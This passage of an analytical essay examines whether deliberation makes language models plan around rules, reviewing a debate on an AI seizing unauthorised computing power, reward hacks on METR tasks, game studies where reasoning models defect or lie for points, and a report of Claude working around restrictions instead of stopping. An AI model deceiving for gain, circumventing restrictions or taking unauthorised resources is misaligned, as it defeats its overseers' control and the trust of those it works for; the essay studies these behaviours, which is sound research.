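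Deliberation is most likely to lead someone to break a rule when she already has a goal that the rule obstructs. She also needs to control what the rule measures, as a householder controls her windows and a self-employed plumber controls his accounts, and the gain has to be worth the effort. If Marta has already decided to steal when she opens the café's accounts, an hour of thought will probably help her do it, but if she is undecided, she may remember why she doesn't want to.

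Laboratory averages can also understate the risk to a rule, because they count every participant equally even though only one person has to discover a way around it. Compton Street would still have lost its windows once one carpenter understood the thresholds, even if most of the householders had been poor at arithmetic and respectful of the law.

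## Whether the comparison carries over to language models

The window tax shows that people can use reasoning to get around a rule that obstructs one of their goals. The fourth step of the argument from human planning is that a reasoning model, which also deliberates on top of learned responses, can do the same.

In an online exchange with another alignment writer, Alex Turner argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the same causal mechanism produces the result in both cases. An engineer can study a spring with an electronic circuit, for instance, because similar equations govern the two. Without a shared mechanism, the human case can support opposite conclusions about AI. People scheme and deceive each other, but Turner pointed out that an optimist could instead generalise from the fact that people also tend to care about each other and haven't destroyed the world.

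His opponent replied that nobody had yet studied a generally intelligent AI, so both sides were relying on uncertain comparisons, one to people and the other to the language models of the time. This is a good reason to be unsure how such an AI would think, but it doesn't meet Turner's condition.

The first three steps don't have to meet it, because they need people only as a counterexample. The fourth step does, so its defenders need to identify something that makes people plan past obstacles and that language models share.

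### People and models side by side

Turner believes that people and models learn their dispositions in a similar way. Both start as networks with roughly random connections and change gradually as they predict what comes next and receive rewards. If he is right, models should acquire many responses that depend on the situation, as people do. That would support the comparison for heuristics, but not for planning.

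A language model has no innate drives like those of a person, whose brain rewards her for food, warmth and, if Byrnes is right, imagined approval. The model's aims come from what its developers reward, the text it learned to imitate and what a user asks it to do. It can still have instrumental goals, because a task such as repairing a program can require it to obtain files, tools and permissions. Like the salesman who wakes up on the 28th wanting to close a deal, it can plan how to reach a goal it never examined.

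Imitating human writing could give a model the results of planning without the ability to plan. A model trained on thousands of accounts of engine repairs can give good advice by repeating what worked. But those accounts also describe what people did when a repair failed, so a model that predicts them well has to learn something about how people deal with obstacles.

Memory also works differently in people and language models. A commuter who notices the gap in the barrier will remember it the next day, and after enough crossings she may use it out of habit. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it loses what it worked out in a conversation unless someone gives it a place to keep notes. But during training, developers reward successful attempts, so a solution the model first found by reasoning can become a learned response.

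The chain of thought serves some of the functions of a person's short-term memory. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and its network does a limited amount of computation for each one. The model can use any intermediate result it writes down for every later token, much as someone multiplying two long numbers uses paper. This lets it compare several routes, which would be hard in a single pass through the network.

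### System 1 and System 2 in one network

Psychologists disagree about whether habit and planning belong to separate systems in people. In a language model, the same weights produce both quick answers and every step of slow ones. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained small language models to favour System 1 or System 2 answers, which helps show what the labels mean in a model.

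The researchers assembled 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a deliberate one. One question is whether it is hard to look past the first travel deal you see. The intuitive answer describes judging every other price against the first, while the deliberate one recommends comparing more options. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and the researchers adjusted their length so that both kinds averaged a little over 80 tokens. They then trained some copies of each model to prefer the intuitive answers and others to prefer the deliberate ones.

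With one of the two training methods they tried, Llama-3-8B got the following shares of test questions right:

| Test | System 1 training | No extra training | System 2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction problems | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| Problems with a single equation | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| School word problems | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
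| Common-sense questions with several hidden steps | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

The training questions were about topics such as travel deals, diets and job interviews, yet they changed how well the model did arithmetic. System 1 training had a small advantage on common sense, and with the other training method the System 2 model did almost as well as the original on the last test.

Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer. As the share of deliberate answers rose, accuracy changed steadily. In these models, System 1 and System 2 are the ends of a range, and training can move a single network along it. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to a separate planner that takes over from the heuristics.

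But the System 2 models may not have been planning. They had learned to prefer careful answers and used more hedging words such as "might". They also wrote more when asked to put their answers into final form, which may explain some of their better results. Asking the original Llama model to think step by step raised its score on the school word problems by only 0.05 percentage points. The researchers think it had already learned to do this in earlier training.

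If one network produces both habit and planning, picturing heuristics in the weights and a separate planner above them is misleading. A trained aversion and a trained eagerness to finish the task can both affect every line of a chain of thought. The aversion therefore has many chances to stop a harmful plan, but the eagerness can influence the same steps.

### A research assistant short of computing power

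After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discussed what would make an AI plan ways around obstacles in an unfinished online dialogue. They imagined an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project. Both accepted that it would have to set objectives, break them into smaller ones, test its ideas and revise its plans. They disagreed about what it would do if it ran short of computing power and could get more only by unauthorised means.

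MacDermott thought that such an AI could be a machine for carrying out research projects, rather than for getting them finished in any way possible. It would choose carefully between experiments but use only the resources it had. It might know how to take over someone else's server but see no reason to.

Gillen first took this to mean a planner with a list of forbidden strategies. He thought such an AI could exist and remain stable, but that giving it the right prohibitions would be about as hard as giving it the right goals. MacDermott instead meant an AI that learns human strategies by imitation, together with some skill at inventing new ones. It may only ever combine familiar tactics in new ways, so if those tactics don't include seizing computing power, the idea may never arise.

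To compare their views, Gillen described a range of programs from memorising to planning. At one end, a program repeats a fixed sequence of actions, and at the other, it works backwards from a target outcome and chooses every action afresh. Programs in between have memorised patterns, which cover more situations the more abstract they are. For example, a driver who knows only "left at the lights, right at the church" is stuck when the road closes. A driver who knows "if a bridge is closed, follow the river to the next one" can cope with many closures, but that rule won't lead her to consider a ferry.

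MacDermott accepted this description and placed his AI some way towards the memorising end. But he thought an AI could be at different points on the range for different activities. It might search ahead when it plays chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. He also distinguished how much an AI knows from how much of that knowledge it uses in planning. It could know how to take over a server without ever considering it as an option.

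Gillen expected a capable AI to combine the two. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some piece of knowledge, find it and use it to plan further. An AI that can do original research must have practised this in thousands of different settings, so it would be strange if it failed to look for missing knowledge only in this one. Gillen accepted that the habit might not carry over to a few unusual cases, but argued that an AI whose habits often failed to carry over would be no good at original research.

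This argument provides the kind of shared mechanism Turner requires. People and research models both face long tasks with many unfamiliar obstacles, and learning to complete such tasks favours general habits for removing obstacles, whatever the learner is made of. Soares's imaginary AI uses general skills of this kind to overcome its aversion to deception.

MacDermott was not convinced that more capable systems search more. The AI systems he knew seemed to improve by memorising more useful results of earlier computation. He compared two chess programs that look ahead in the same way. One judges the final positions by a few hand-written rules, and the other by accurate values it has learned. The second plays much better and seems more single-minded about winning, although it plans no more than the first. A commuter who looks two steps ahead would likewise improve if she had a better estimate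 of the journey from the pier.

Gillen answered that he would count any system as a planner if it kept reaching its goal despite new obstacles, even if someone had built it from memorised pieces. This definition makes it true by definition that a good researcher plans, but it doesn't settle whether the planning extends to forbidden servers, so Gillen needed a separate argument for that.

Gillen argued that any truly original six-month project would have more than ten parts less like the AI's training data than the search for extra computing power. The search consists of familiar steps: realising what is missing, looking for a source, trying several ways to get access, and looking elsewhere if they fail. He thought an AI that can invent a new method should have no trouble with that. MacDermott said he had no refutation and needed to think about it. Neither of them could say exactly how to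 measure "different". MacDermott also preferred to ask what the AI would be inclined to do rather than what it could do, and Gillen agreed that this was what he had meant.

Such an AI could very likely find the server, but the argument is weaker evidence that it would take the server over. A human researcher learns many ways to get past obstacles, but also which obstacles to leave alone. She will rewrite a program that doesn't run, but she won't rewrite a colleague's results. If developers consistently reward a model for respecting limits, its general habit of looking for resources may include checking whether it is allowed to use them. Gillen would need to show that training teaches models how to get past obstacles more reliably than it teaches them which ones to leave alone. That may well be true, because respect for limits, like honesty, is harder to reward than a finished task.

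MacDermott supposes that the AI might not have learned the idea of seizing computing power, but human writing is full of break-ins, thefts and stolen passwords. Even if the AI rarely came up with the idea itself, it could find it in a user's message or on a web page, just as a friend could suggest to Marta that she take money from the till.

### Knowledge that a plan can't reach

MacDermott's next objection was based on the reversal curse, in which a language model can recall a fact in one direction only. A model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A trick that depended on the connection would therefore be easier for the model to plan against Cruise than against his mother. If a model stores its knowledge this way, a general habit of looking for useful knowledge won't find all of it, and what it does find will depend on accidents of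 training.

Gillen agreed that some knowledge is harder to retrieve, and observed that people who can recite the alphabet struggle to say it backwards. But he distinguished knowledge from the methods for finding it. Someone who can't remember a name may think of many related things, or consider where she could look it up. These methods also work for passwords and chemical formulas. A model with such methods could always start looking for computing power, even if it needed time to work out the details.

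The reversal curse shows that a plan may have gaps, but it does little to stop a model that can keep trying. For example, a model that can't name Pfeiffer's son from memory can look her up online.

### Habits that planning might override

MacDermott then tried to show that training can shape an AI's plans without giving it a new goal. He described three cases:

- Developers train a model to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". MacDermott was more than 80% confident that it would learn a simple rule for such prompts, and would not search for ways to say "blah".
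- They train a model to solve hard problems without using the letter g in its chain of thought. It would find synonyms, but it might also become less likely to use a technique called "graph aggregation".
- They train a model to favour the research style of one computer scientist. It might overlook good ideas that didn't suit that style, although nothing in it weighed style against results.

Gillen disputed the first case at length, suggesting that the model might instead find "blah" beautiful or feel something like a compulsion to say it. He eventually agreed that MacDermott was probably right about a single token, but remained unsure about behaviour spanning many tokens. In the second case, he accepted that the model's choice of methods would probably shift when a problem had many solutions. When only one solution worked, he expected the model to use it however many g's it contained, because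 training would have punished failure.

He also accepted that training can give an AI habits that affect its plans without being goals, but he doubted that these habits would last. An AI that had spent six months on a project and read other people's work might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas. It could then practise having them, just as Ruthenis's agent examines a reflex and overrules it. Gillen expected the favoured style to survive better if the AI valued it as a goal.

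By the end, Gillen and MacDermott disagreed less than when they started. Gillen had granted that much of an AI's behaviour may come from things other than goals, and MacDermott had not answered Gillen's main argument. They still disagreed about whether a habit that limits an AI's methods would last if it got in the way of a hard task. For people, the answer seems to depend on whether they endorse the habit. A scientist who learns that she has been ignoring a useful method will probably start using it, but she won't see her reluctance to steal data as a weakness in her methods.

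### What models can do now

Gillen thought at the time that language models mostly lacked what he called robust planning, which keeps working when totally new obstacles appear. He mentioned that models failed on easy versions of well-known riddles because they completed the pattern of the usual answer. For example, when asked how a farmer can cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds them both, a model might give the many crossings needed for a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

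Models have since become far better at long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this with a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. They then fit a curve to each model's results, which has roughly this form:

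chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that models had an 80% chance of success only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours.

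The exact figures are uncertain, partly because people take different lengths of time over the same task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that this variation could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that it is much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

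A long horizon is evidence of robust planning because the steps of a long task depend on one another. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A model that relied on a memorised sequence of repairs would soon get stuck.

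AI systems have also solved problems that no one had been able to solve. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how a Claude model found the central method for one refutation without human input. No earlier text contained these solutions, so the models can't have memorised them.

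Gillen's argument was about an AI that could produce research results unknown to humanity. Such systems now exist in mathematics and theoretical computer science. His doubt about whether language models could plan past new obstacles is out of date in those fields, and his suggestion that a chain of thought might make such planning possible looks right.

Models are less impressive on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best recent models were close to an acceptable standard, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at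 real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

This unevenness gives some support to MacDermott, who expected an AI to pursue goals competently in some activities and not in others. Models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where developers can most easily reward correct answers. A fully general planner would depend less on where it had practised. But models may do badly at designing tests because they can't tell a good design from a bad one. In that case they would lack judgement about the goal rather than the ability to plan towards it.

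### Competence and unwanted means

None of these results shows whether a capable model would use means that its developers don't want. In mathematics, nobody can copy a proof that hasn't been written, and a proof checker rejects any step that breaks the rules. Mathematics therefore tests planning without offering a forbidden way to succeed, as do the board games that people played for the first time.

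A model may sometimes be able to get a high score on METR's tasks without doing the work. METR's staff search the results for such cases, known as reward hacks, and rescore them where necessary. The time horizon is meant to measure what a model achieves by acceptable means, so two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in how often they tried to cheat.

The success of recent models doesn't show how they plan. Gillen would expect a model that finds new proofs to have general habits for getting past obstacles. MacDermott could reply that it has learned very many mathematical techniques and combines them well. Developers can also run many attempts at once and keep one a checker accepts, so the system may search widely even if each attempt follows familiar patterns.

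An experimenter could test the two views by giving a capable model a research task, blocking the permitted route and leaving a forbidden one open. If MacDermott is right, the forbidden route should seldom appear in the model's reasoning, even when the model has enough information to find it. If Gillen is right, it should appear often, and the model should take it unless it has a firm goal of staying within its limits. A model might also consider the route and reject it, as Marta did when she thought of the till and decided to sell her guitar.

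## What reasoning does to the conduct of language models

Gillen and MacDermott had no experiment to settle how a capable model would treat a forbidden route. Researchers have since run many simpler experiments, comparing how a model acts when it can write out its reasoning first and when it can't. In most of them, the model plays a game for points, so it can be selfish or dishonest but has no security measures to bypass.

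A model that acts more selfishly after reasoning could do so for at least four reasons:

- It plans. It works out which choice earns the most points and makes that choice because it is pursuing points.
- It imitates economics. Textbooks on these games usually conclude that a rational player keeps her money, and a model that writes an analysis of the game may reproduce the usual conclusion.
- It responds to the prompt. An instruction to reason in numbered steps, for instance, may lead it to play the part of a strategist.
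- It has a scoring habit. Training rewarded it for doing well on tasks, so it goes for the highest number without regard to what the points are for.

Only the first would be strong support for the argument from human planning, although the reasons can combine.

### Six games for points

Li and Shirado (2025) tested five families of models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. The title comes from experiments in which people who decided quickly gave more, a pattern that a large replication did not confirm.

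Three of their six games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can keep 100 points or give them to its partner, who then receives 200. The public goods game has the same rules as the human version, except that each player contributes either all of her 100 points or none. A player who contributes therefore loses 50 points and raises the group's total by 100.

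Each model played each game 100 times. The first figure in each cell is for the version without reasoning and the second for the version with it:

| Models | Share given away, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
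| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% |

The other three games measure whether a model will give up points to punish unfairness. In one, the model sees player B take points from player C and can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%. Reasoning lowered the rate for Gemini and Qwen too, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished B every time, slightly more often than their counterparts without reasoning.

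R1's results are hard to explain as planning to earn points. It never contributed to the pot, yet it always gave up points to punish someone who had done it no harm. Punishing might earn points later if the players met again, but so might contributing. The pattern looks more like two stock answers, one about free-riding and one about justice.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both, play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 that full cooperation would add, while all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 a little more. In groups with two of each, the share of players cooperating fell from about 58% to below 50%.

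If o1 was planning, it planned badly, since every copy in an all-o1 group would have earned far more if all of them had contributed. The researchers had not told the models that the game would continue, which partly excuses o1's choices in the early rounds, but by the fifth or sixth round a good planner would have expected another.

### One model with and without reasoning

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI also trained the two models differently. The Gemini and DeepSeek pairs have the same problem. The comparisons within Claude 3.7 and within Qwen3-30B are better evidence, because the researchers only switched the thinking on or off. With reasoning on, Claude cooperated only slightly less, while Qwen stopped cooperating altogether.

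It takes very little reasoning to see that keeping the points yields more. Claude could presumably work this out as easily as Qwen, so the difference between them probably lies in how each uses the answer. That fits shard theorists' view that a mind's other dispositions determine what its planning is for.

The researchers also prompted GPT-4o to reason in a set number of steps before playing the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. These tests change the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning, so the change in prompt may have caused some of the fall.

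In one five-step chain of thought, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed cooperating, analysed defecting, compared the outcomes, and then took account of uncertainty and maximised self-interest. Li and Shirado had not asked it to maximise anything. In their prompt, which the preprint of the study quotes exactly, they described the payoffs and added that preferable strategies are uncertain. A player who cared about the group could make the same calculations and conclude that giving up 50 points to create 100 is worthwhile. Reasoning led GPT-4o from self-interest to a choice, but the self-interest came from something else, and unlike the agent Herd imagines, GPT-4o did not question it.

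Li and Shirado suggest that developers train models to give cooperative answers, while the techniques for reasoning come from work on beating people at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The claim about cooperative answers is plausible, but the claim about games is a stretch, because developers train reasoning heavily on mathematics and programming, which have no opponent. A habit of seeking a high score, learned from such problems, would explain the result more simply.

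### The language of bargaining

Some models use economic language even when the task has nothing to do with economics. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers gave groups of models a task in which they could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, and both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to talk of trades, although the task involved no market. A planner might withhold information in the hope of getting something for it, but inventing a market looks more like imitation.

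In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found similar language in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round. In every round, each copy could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people did in the experiment that inspired the study. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Models whose cooperation collapsed in this way were much more likely than cooperative ones to justify their choices by citing the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

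The same study contains a result that points the other way. OpenAI's o3-mini has three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with each:

| Effort | Tokens contributed | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| High | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The researchers could afford only one run at high effort, and in that run the model was generous in some rounds and selfish in others. Still, if reasoning only helped the model see that selfishness earns more, more reasoning should not have raised contributions. The model also punished more relative to how much it rewarded, which was closer to what people did but lowered its average earnings.

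### What a model reasons about

A long game gives a model more to reason about. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. The researchers told the models that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another and instructed them in the prompt to aim for long-term reward.

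In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a longer record of past rounds reduced cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, and in 21% when it could see eighty. Removing the written reasoning often made the decline smaller. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and only 6.9% of the time with it. But the researchers chose, for each model, the game in which it did worst. In the other three games, Llama cooperated every time even with reasoning and the full record.

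The content of the record affected cooperation more than its length did. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which everyone had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered. They think written reasoning worsens the loss of cooperation because the model lists past betrayals, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

This is poor planning too. With a 99% chance of another round after each one, a player can expect about 99 more. Forgiving an opponent risks a loss in one round and could bring a gain in all the rest, so a model that aimed for long-term reward and reasoned well would usually try it. The models seem instead to have continued the pattern of the earlier rounds.

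Researchers can also change the pattern through training or prompts. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning from the public goods game that focused on the long run. When the model could see eighty past rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in a game about trust that the training had not covered. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated more, and first defected later, when the prompt stressed the long run. A planner would respond this way because cooperation earns more in a longer game, but so would a model that took the wording as a hint to cooperate.

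### Later models

Newer models are not generally less cooperative than older ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted opponent. Among older models without built-in reasoning, average cooperation ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. Three reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) averaged between 52% and 57%.

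The reasoning models also adapted more to how the opponent played, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous opponent and 18% with one who exploited them. In a second game, cooperating gave the higher payoff whatever the other player did. The older models cooperated in only about 60% of rounds, and the reasoning models in all of them. A model that had only learned that rational players defect would have defected here too, so simple imitation of textbooks can't explain the reasoning models' choices.

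In the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, mutual cooperation earned 5 points and cheating a cooperative opponent earned 7. Against a generous opponent, GPT-5.2 always cheated in this round and Claude 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation, and otherwise sometimes cheated.

GPT-5.2's choice is among the better signs of planning in these games, because it depended on there being no later rounds for it to affect. Textbooks also describe last-round cheating, so the choice could still be a more sophisticated kind of imitation. Claude 4.6 played the same game for the same payoffs and could reason about them just as explicitly, so its restraint must come from something other than an inability to see the opportunity to cheat.

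de Melo and colleagues caution that the newer models differ from the older ones in size and training as well as in reasoning. When they reduced the newer models' thinking, the models still did better than the older generation at the game in which cooperating always pays. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from training. They did not run the same model with its reasoning switched off entirely.

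### Cooperation that brings no advantage

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) looked for motives directly by changing what a model could gain from cooperating. The model earns credits to pay for its own upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of work that pay different amounts to itself and to another model.

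OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 extra credits for a copy of itself when the prompt called the copy its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork". Only that word changed and the consequences were identical, so the difference can't come from the model working out the consequences.

Sol also gave more to others when the prompt stated that future partners would see its choices, which fits planning for a good reputation. In another condition, the researchers told Sol that they would run the test many times and score the model on its average credits. Its copies would have raised that average by helping one another, but Sol became less generous to almost everyone and pursued its own credits in the current round, much as one would expect from a scoring habit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came closer to planning in this condition, since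 it put more weight on credits earned by its own copies. In the ordinary condition, it had valued other models' credits as highly as its own, whether or not anyone would find out what it chose.

The chain of thought doesn't establish which motive drove the behaviour. Perrault and Wilder checked whether the factor that had changed the models' behaviour appeared in their reasoning. It usually did for GLM-5.3, whose full reasoning they could read. For Sol they had only summaries, which left out several of the shifts almost entirely. They stress that small changes in framing can greatly alter these models' behaviour.

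### Lying when it pays

Taylor and Bergen (2025) studied whether models lie without anyone suggesting it in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* The model chooses A or B and sends a message to the other player, who then chooses. In the main game, one player wins exactly when the other loses, so a model can gain by lying about its choice. In one variation, the other player has already chosen, which makes a lie useless. In another, both players do best by coordinating. The last variation adds a reminder to the main game that lying is morally wrong.

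The researchers ran each version 144 times and counted the lies. These are four of the eight models:

| Model | Main game | Other player has already chosen | Both gain by coordinating | Main game with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 | 31 | 15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 | 61 | 58 |

All four models lied much less when a lie could no longer influence anyone, as a planner would. But the three other than Claude Opus lied almost as often when they shared an interest with the other player and had no reason to mislead her. They may have been imitating the bluffing common in such games, or making mistakes. The reminder stopped GPT-4 Turbo from lying but hardly affected Llama, so the prompt's influence also varies widely between models.

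None of the eight is a reasoning model. Taylor and Bergen measured reasoning ability with a mathematics test and reported that models with higher scores tended to lie more. The relationship is loose, since Claude Sonnet scored 41% but lied more often than Claude Opus, which scored 61%. The comparison shows at most that more capable models lie more, which they could do without deliberating.

### Reasoning that makes models more honest

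Deliberation itself had the opposite effect in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), which gave models everyday dilemmas with an honest and a dishonest option. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models either answered at once or first reasoned for 1 to 64 sentences.

The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered at once. Reasoning made them more likely to choose it, across model families and sizes, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say become less honest when they have time to think, but the evidence on people varies with whom the lie would harm.

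To test whether the models chose honesty because they found good arguments for it, the researchers gave another model the reasoning without the final decision and asked it to predict the choice. It was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest but only 53% when it was dishonest, little better than chance. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

Yuan and colleagues propose instead that dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling another answer, or adding random noise inside the network turned many dishonest answers into honest ones and few honest answers into dishonest ones. Reasoning may do the same regardless of its content, so a model could become more honest without weighing the consequences of lying. Suppose each sentence of reasoning has a 30% chance of switching the model from leaning toward a dishonest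 answer to leaning toward an honest one, and a 3% chance of doing the reverse. A model that starts out leaning honest 80% of the time would do so 84% of the time after one sentence and 89% after four, eventually settling at about 91%.

Asking the models to reason also had some effect before they had written any reasoning, which suggests that the prompt itself influenced them. Imitation could also contribute. People who write about moral dilemmas usually favour honesty, while people who write about the prisoner's dilemma usually explain why a rational player defects. A model that reproduces what normally follows each kind of question would become more honest in this experiment and more selfish in Li and Shirado's. The experiment is also limited because the models only chose which option to recommend and had nothing to lose themselves by being honest.

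Developers can also train a model to recall a written policy and reason about how it applies before answering, a method that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. This reasoning could help the model follow the policy more closely, since it puts the relevant rule in the model's context just before the answer. But the training teaches the model to obey the policy as well as to reason about it. To find out what the reasoning adds, researchers would have to compare the trained model with a copy that had learned the same policy but had to answer without reasoning first.

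### Tact and flattery

Reasoning may strengthen whichever aim a model already has. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied a milder conflict, between telling the truth and sparing someone's feelings. In a typical case, a speaker privately gives a friend's cake one star out of five and has to choose among eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted the choices to a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people:

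value of a remark = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression

Information is how well the remark conveys the true rating, and kindness is how good it makes the listener feel. Impression is how well it shows the listener the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. The number φ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The ω's are the weights that best explain the choices.

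By default, models that reasoned had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, meaning they presented themselves as more truthful. Medium reasoning effort had no more effect than low effort. But when the prompt told the models to make the listener feel good, reasoning moved them towards flattery, with little weight on information and much on appearing kind. The sharpest change came between no reasoning and a little. Either planning towards the prompt's aim or playing the flatterer more thoroughly would produce this shift. The default result fits better with a habit learned from scored training, since training on problems with correct answers might make a model favour accuracy.

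Some zero-effort comparisons used a different model, such as GPT-4o against o4-mini, so part of the change may come from differences in training. Murthy and colleagues also found that reasoning had a weaker effect when the prompt asked for informative remarks, or for a balance of the two, so if reasoning amplifies a model's aims, it does not amplify them all equally.

### Restrictions in real work

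Games leave out the situation that Gillen and MacDermott discussed, in which a model has a task but is forbidden to do it the easiest way. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Economic texts are an unlikely source of this behaviour, so the remaining possible explanations are planning, the prompt and a trained habit of finishing tasks.

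When a model works around a restriction, planning and habit could each supply part of the behavior. The model might pursue the end of every task out of habit, as a salesman might pursue every deal, and then plan a way past whatever blocks it. In such a plan, the restriction would be just another obstacle. Or the whole response could be habitual, if the model had met many similar obstacles in training and learned to try the next method whenever one failed. The prompt also matters, because a model may mistake a restriction for a technical fault if nobody has told it otherwise.

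### Telling the explanations apart

Outcome devaluation, the method Adams and Dickinson used on rats, would help distinguish planning from habit. A researcher could make a model's goal worthless by cancelling its task just before the model reaches the restriction. If the model was planning to complete the task, it should stop, because it no longer has a reason to get past the restriction, but it may carry on if it has a habit of overcoming obstacles.

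Two further changes would test the other possibilities. The researcher could state that the restriction is deliberate, which should stop a model from working around it if the model had mistaken it for a fault. She could also use a kind of restriction that did not appear in the model's training. A model that plans should still find a way around it, while one that has only learned specific workarounds should fail.

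For the public goods game, she could take a single model, switch its reasoning on and off, and change one feature at a time:

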